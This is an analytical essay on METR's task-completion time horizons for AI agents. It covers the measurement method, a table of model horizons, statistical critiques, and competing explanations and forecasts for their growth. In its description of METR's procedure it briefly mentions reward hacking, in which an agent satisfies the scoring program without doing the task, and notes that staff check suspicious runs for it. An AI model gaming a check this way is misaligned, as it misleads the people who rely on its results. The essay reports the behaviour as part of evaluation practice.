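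In July 2026, by contrast, agents under one engineer completed an 11-day port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. A port suits agents better than most long projects because the old program settles most questions about what the new one should do. The agents therefore needed less judgement than long tasks usually demand, and they could check their work against a program that already ran. The engineer could also notice when the work was going in the wrong direction, which the agents in Wang and colleagues' failed runs rarely did themselves.

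## What the growth of task horizons shows

Agents still lose track of long tasks, but the length of task they can finish has grown quickly. GPT-4, released in March 2023, completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. METR's comparable figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added to its chart in May 2026, is at least 16 hours. The web did not gain a mass of records of long projects in those three years, so anyone who blames web text for the early failures has to explain the improvement.

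Defenders of the argument can answer that developers supplied the missing experience through reinforcement learning. A sceptic can answer that models became more reliable at each step, and that the missing records never mattered much. METR's tasks may also be so tidy and easy to check that the growth is weak evidence of what models can do on real projects. These explanations lead to different predictions about which models improved, when, and on what kind of work.

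### How METR measures a time horizon

METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and has since enlarged the set of tasks. The current procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, has five steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can mark. There are now 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
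2. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. They are contractors with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less.
3. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring program without doing the task.
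4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, *p*, from the task's length in human time, *t*.
5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic regression:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α reflects how capable the agent is, and β how much its odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

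Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two points determine the curve of success rate against task length. Each doubling of length cuts the odds of success by only about a third, so the model should complete about 81 per cent of one-hour tasks, 60 per cent of six-hour tasks and 40 per cent of 24-hour tasks. Because the curve is shallow, small improvements in success rate lengthen the horizon considerably. For example, raising success on 24-hour tasks from 40 to 50 per cent would double the horizon.

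The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent works on it. METR says agents usually finish several times faster than people, largely because they look up fewer things and often write in one attempt what takes a person several.

### The figures and their limits

The first four rows of the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the next three come from Metavert's copy of the later data file.

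| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
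| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

On 3 March 2026, between the dates of the two sources, METR fixed an error in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered its estimate for Opus 4.5 by 8 per cent, from 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours) in January to about 4.9 hours. In a research note on modelling assumptions that month, METR put the reduction for recent models at up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with the width of the intervals.

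The measured rate of growth depends on the starting date and the choice of tasks. In the January figures, the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, which means it multiplied by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. METR's older set of 170 tasks had given a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. On the newer set, GPT-4's horizon was 35 per cent shorter and GPT-5's was 55 per cent longer, which made the measured growth faster.

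METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the data give little indication of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon is 60.6 hours, about twice the length of the longest task in the set.

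Forecasters underestimated progress even before that limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* records a median forecast of a 24-hour task horizon for the best model at the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached half of that in February 2026, two and a half months after the release of Opus 4.5.

METR tried to raise the ceiling in November 2026 with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also describe the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Exponential growth continued on tasks that a program can check.

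### Are the minutes real?

Converting an agent's ability into human minutes assumes that a task gets harder for an AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with a flexible curve, fitted to the data, that could only rise or stay level.

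The curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task was hardly harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. The new curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agreed for the strongest systems.

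This affects the label on the vertical axis more than the trend. Nguyen and Fithian's method also estimates each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, those estimates match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore track growing ability well even though its scale in minutes is unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the straight line may not continue for tasks longer than those in the current set, which go up to about 30 hours.

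The human times are a second source of error. METR uses an expert's estimate instead of a measured time for 29 per cent of its tasks, by Nguyen and Fithian's count, and ignores attempts in which people failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried these uncertainties through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could be wrong too, but it is impossible to tell from the published data whether it did.

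Horizon estimates also depend on the tools people use when they are timed. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates horizons on a different benchmark, reports that METR let people use language models when it timed them on one group of machine learning tasks. That would make those tasks look shorter and the agents' horizons lower.

When a horizon is estimated at 12 hours, the true figure could easily be 5 or 25, but it is fairly safe to say that horizons on these tasks doubled every few months.

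### Reinforcement learning as the source of experience

If reinforcement learning supplied the experience of long tasks that web text lacks, task horizons should have grown slowly while developers relied on pretraining and quickly once they trained models on the models' own attempts. Gains should also be largest on tasks whose results a program can check, since those are the easiest to train on.

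The timing of the growth fits the argument well. METR measured horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes for two versions of GPT-4. In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a chat model that didn't reason at length before answering. Its horizon on METR's new task set and testing software was 5 minutes, with an interval of 3 to 10, so the horizon had grown by about half a doubling in 14 months. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train models to reason. On the same tasks and software, o3, released 11 months after GPT-4o, reached 119 minutes, or four and a half more doublings.

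The comparison has weaknesses because OpenAI also changed other things between the two models, including how they used tools, and o3 writes far more before it acts. A cleaner test would use GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025 and had improved mainly by scaling up pretraining. If pretraining alone lengthens horizons, GPT-4.5 should have come close to the reasoning models released around the same time. METR's log does not list GPT-4.5 among the models added since March 2025.

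Longer reasoning at the time of use explains only part of the rise. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ord which found that giving a model more compute per task brings sharply diminishing returns on METR's tests. If writing more were enough, an untrained model with a large token allowance would catch up. The models seem to have learned to use the text they write well.

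A June 2026 estimate put the horizon of GPT-5.5, when made to answer without writing out any chain of thought, at about 3 minutes, roughly the same as GPT-4's in 2023. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval of 0.8 to 62 minutes. METR has published no horizon for GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on, so only looser comparisons are possible, such as with GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours.

Taken at face value, the estimate suggests that models have improved little at what they can do in one pass, and that most of the growth came from working through tasks in writing. The missing-data argument would predict this, since finished products omit written working. But removing the chain of thought also removes the model's notes. A skilled person who couldn't write anything down would also lose most of a 12-hour horizon, whatever their training.

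The source of the growth also affects whether it can last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written in early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing. This is presumably because the computing used for reinforcement learning can grow tenfold in a year while it is a small share of the total, but only about as fast as the total once it is a large share.

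The best evidence since then shows no slowdown. METR spent 11 weeks examining data inside Anthropic. It found that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on easily measured tasks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR judged that a large amount of new data might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

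Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Economists have argued that rising spending explains much of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI labour helped but attributes part of the faster progress to reinforcement learning. The two causes may overlap, because AI labour could be producing tasks, tests and practice environments, which would give models the additional practice that the experience explanation requires.

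### Reliability at each step

By the error-accumulation formula, making fewer mistakes per step would by itself lengthen horizons. Fogelson and colleagues argue that, under the usual laws relating a model's prediction error to its training compute, halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute, so doubling the horizon would too.

That is far too much compute to explain the record. GPT-5's horizon was 61 times GPT-4's, or 5.9 doublings, which at 90 times the compute per doubling would require about 400 billion times as much compute. No developer increased training compute by anything close to that. Fogelson and colleagues count "effective" compute, which includes better algorithms and better data, but according to the missing-data argument, better data is what models needed. Their calculation also treats every token as an independent chance to fail, which does not match real work.

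Fogelson and colleagues also cite an empirical study that found a power law between task horizons and training compute, in which multiplying compute by a fixed factor multiplies the horizon by another fixed factor. The study inferred some of its horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them. Compute, reinforcement learning and agent software all grew over the same years, so a correlation with any one of them doesn't show that it caused the longer horizons.

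Repeated runs test more directly whether agents fail through random slips. If they did, an agent would pass some attempts at a task and fail others. METR reports that GPT-5, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, passed all six attempts on about a third of the tasks, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, all six would have the same result only 3 per cent of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the systems. Every run had the same result in 83 per cent of system-task pairs, while METR's fitted probabilities predicted about 60 per cent.

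Most failures therefore occur because the task requires something the agent reliably can't do. This rules out a uniform rate of random slips, but a milder version of the reliability explanation remains possible. Models may master one kind of step after another and consistently fail tasks that contain a step they haven't mastered. The data don't show whether they lack facts, techniques, or habits of long work such as abandoning a failed approach.

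The claim that missing records never mattered much on these tasks has better support. A task that takes a person two hours may include an hour of searching documentation and four failed drafts. An agent that knows the documentation and writes the program in one go skips the searching and the failed drafts. A model that learned from finished code is well prepared to do this, so some of the growth in horizons may come from skill at producing finished products. METR describes a typical multi-hour task differently, as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to somebody who remembers what they have already tried.

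Some of the growth may also come from the software around the model. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that this software often limits the length of task an agent can complete, and that the same model finishes longer tasks with better software. METR's change of testing software lowered o3's horizon on the older tasks from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. These differences are modest beside a 61-fold rise, although both test set-ups were simple and built for general use.

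### Tidy tasks and real work

If task horizons mainly reflect how well METR's tasks suit a machine, agents should do much worse when instructions are vague or a person judges the result, and this gap should remain as horizons grow.

METR has found such a gap itself. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than paid work, which often depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and other people. In its original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the overall quality of the result instead of whether it passed automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, reports that the software's maintainers rejected half of the agents' changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

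A rejection rate of a half doesn't undo the trend. If maintainers accepted half of the work that passed the tests at every task length, an agent could never produce acceptable work more than half the time. But the task length at which it did so a quarter of the time would be the same as its ordinary 50 per cent horizon, so it would grow just as fast. The trend would be misleading only if the share of passing work that maintainers rejected rose with task length or as models got better at passing tests.

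Data from inside AI companies suggests that this may be happening. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on tasks their staff gave to AI. He estimates that the models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting that figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. He finds that METR-style horizons estimated from the models' scores on a general index of capability are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

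Part of this gap comes from how METR defines task length. METR's contractors come to each task with little background, and a specialist who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. A task that METR calls two hours long could therefore take an employee as little as 12 minutes. Even after dividing by ten, the estimated horizons are three to four times too long. METR also hadn't measured those models, so the estimates are extrapolations and the index may overstate what METR would have found. Naam's more troubling claim is that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

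The November update includes METR's own evidence on judgement. Newsroom America's account describes two AI research tasks that a program can't easily mark. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But according to the same account, METR rated test designs from recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings on test design seem inconsistent, perhaps because one measures whether the staff would use a design and the other measures how good it is. In either case, quality has improved on a task that is difficult to practise automatically.

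Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same account, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, but people disagree about why. The employees' tasks may need more judgement. They may also be badly specified, in which case a new human colleague would struggle with them too.

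All this supports the view that horizons overstate progress on real projects, but they are still informative. Real work contains many tidy stretches, and an agent with a horizon of 12 hours can take over longer ones than an agent with a horizon of 4 minutes. The untidiness of real work is also consistent with the missing-data argument, because finished documents leave out most of what METR's tasks leave out, such as changing requirements, background from earlier conversations and decisions that nobody wrote down.

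### What each explanation implies for pace

Language models became good at exams in many subjects at about the same time, because pretraining covered all of those subjects. Whether skill at long tasks will spread in the same way depends on what caused task horizons to grow.

If better reliability caused the growth, horizons should lengthen in all fields together, with some fields a constant distance behind others. METR's follow-up work found something like this. Horizons in other domains followed similar exponential trends but differed greatly in absolute length. On this view, extrapolation is reasonable. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, nearly four doublings beyond Opus 4.6's horizon. Counting from that model's release, software agents would complete such tasks half the time by January 2027 if horizons double every 89 days, by mid-2027 at 131 days, and by early 2028 at 196 days.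 All three dates depend on task lengths that METR can't yet measure reliably.

The conversion to human time may also fail outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies in which the time people needed was a poor predictor of what an AI could do, in understanding videos and across a broad range of paid work. In such fields, an agent might complete some tasks that take people a week but fail at some that take them ten minutes, so a forecast based on task length would be of little use.

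If reinforcement learning supplied the experience of long tasks, the skill should spread field by field, starting where developers can most easily check results or collect records. Software and mathematics would come first, and choosing a research direction would come much later, because success there is hard to define and slow to confirm. Practice also takes far more resources as tasks get longer, so growth could slow even in software unless developers find ways to learn more from each run. But if AI systems now do much of the work of building new practice tasks, the fields could follow one another quickly.

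Naam's 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real tasks grew as fast as METR's, they would reach the same lengths about 15 months later at a doubling time of 89 days, or 22 months later at 131 days. But if they are growing more slowly, as Naam reports, the lag lengthens every month and the projected dates for month-long tasks are far too early.

A field such as historical research, where developers have done little reinforcement learning and people must judge the results, would provide a useful test. If agents' horizons there rise as fast as in software, practice on code has taught them something general about long work. If horizons there stay short while software horizons reach weeks, Ord's expectation was right, and progress in each field will depend on records and practice from that field.
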